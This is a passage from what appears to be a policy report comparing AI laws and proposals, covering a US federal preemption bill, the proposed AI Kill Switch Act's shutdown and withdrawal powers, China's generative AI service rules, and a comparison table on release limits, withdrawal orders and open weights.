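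The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that, under this approach, somebody has to decide which state laws are "more protective". A state rule with a stricter release limit but lighter reporting would be hard to classify. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January will have to start again.

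A narrower proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. In an emergency such as a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit its model, and a company that refused could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who introduced the bill, wanted a vote before the end of the year, but it was still in committee in late November.

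A looser limit for hosted models relies on being able to withdraw them, and a duty to keep a working off switch would make withdrawal more dependable. But the bill has gaps where speed matters most. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems that cost over $100 million to train and that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. thezvi objects that a new model would start out uncovered because it has no revenue from the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, although the Hugging Face breach that prompted the bill began in a test.

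The bill doesn't cover published weights at all, because they can't have an off switch. This spares open-weight developers a duty they couldn't meet, but a company could also avoid the duty by giving up control of its model, unless another rule governs the decision to publish.

### China

China's most influential AI standards body published version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a response to the worldwide spread of open-source models and to models that reason step by step, alongside the Communist Party's long-standing concern with information content. A third version followed in September 2026. The first two versions were guidance, with no penalties and no procedure for blocking a release, but DeepSeek's internal policy shows that such guidance can still influence a company.

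The binding rules are older and apply to services. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow rules on content, data and security. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. The authorities can suspend a service if the company refuses to correct violations or if the violations are serious.

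These rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. Publishing weights alone therefore appears to fall outside them, although a company that uses those weights to build a public chatbot has to comply. The state can shut down the chatbot, but the rules give it no comparable control over the published weights. A Chinese developer therefore faces stricter legal checks for offering a dangerous model as a public chatbot than for publishing its weights, even though the chatbot is easier to withdraw.

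The next table compares the main laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Advance limit on risk | Power to stop a release | Power to order withdrawal | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No figure; signatories of the code set their own criteria, with a safety margin | Commission can restrict availability, but release needs no approval | Yes, including recall | Full duties for models with systemic risk; no practical way to recover copies |
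| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | A legal ban on releases above the limit | Developers had to be able to shut models down | Limit covered publication; shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Thresholds chosen and published by the developer | No specific power | No specific power | Same disclosure duties as hosted models |
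| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, as a benchmark for assessors | Emergency order | Emergency order for up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Orders cover altered versions but not independent holders |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | None | None before a model is in service | Emergency order to slow or shut down | Outside the bill |
| China's 2023 rules on public AI services | No figure; some services need a security assessment | Through assessment and registration of some services | Authorities can suspend a service | Publication alone appears to be exempt |
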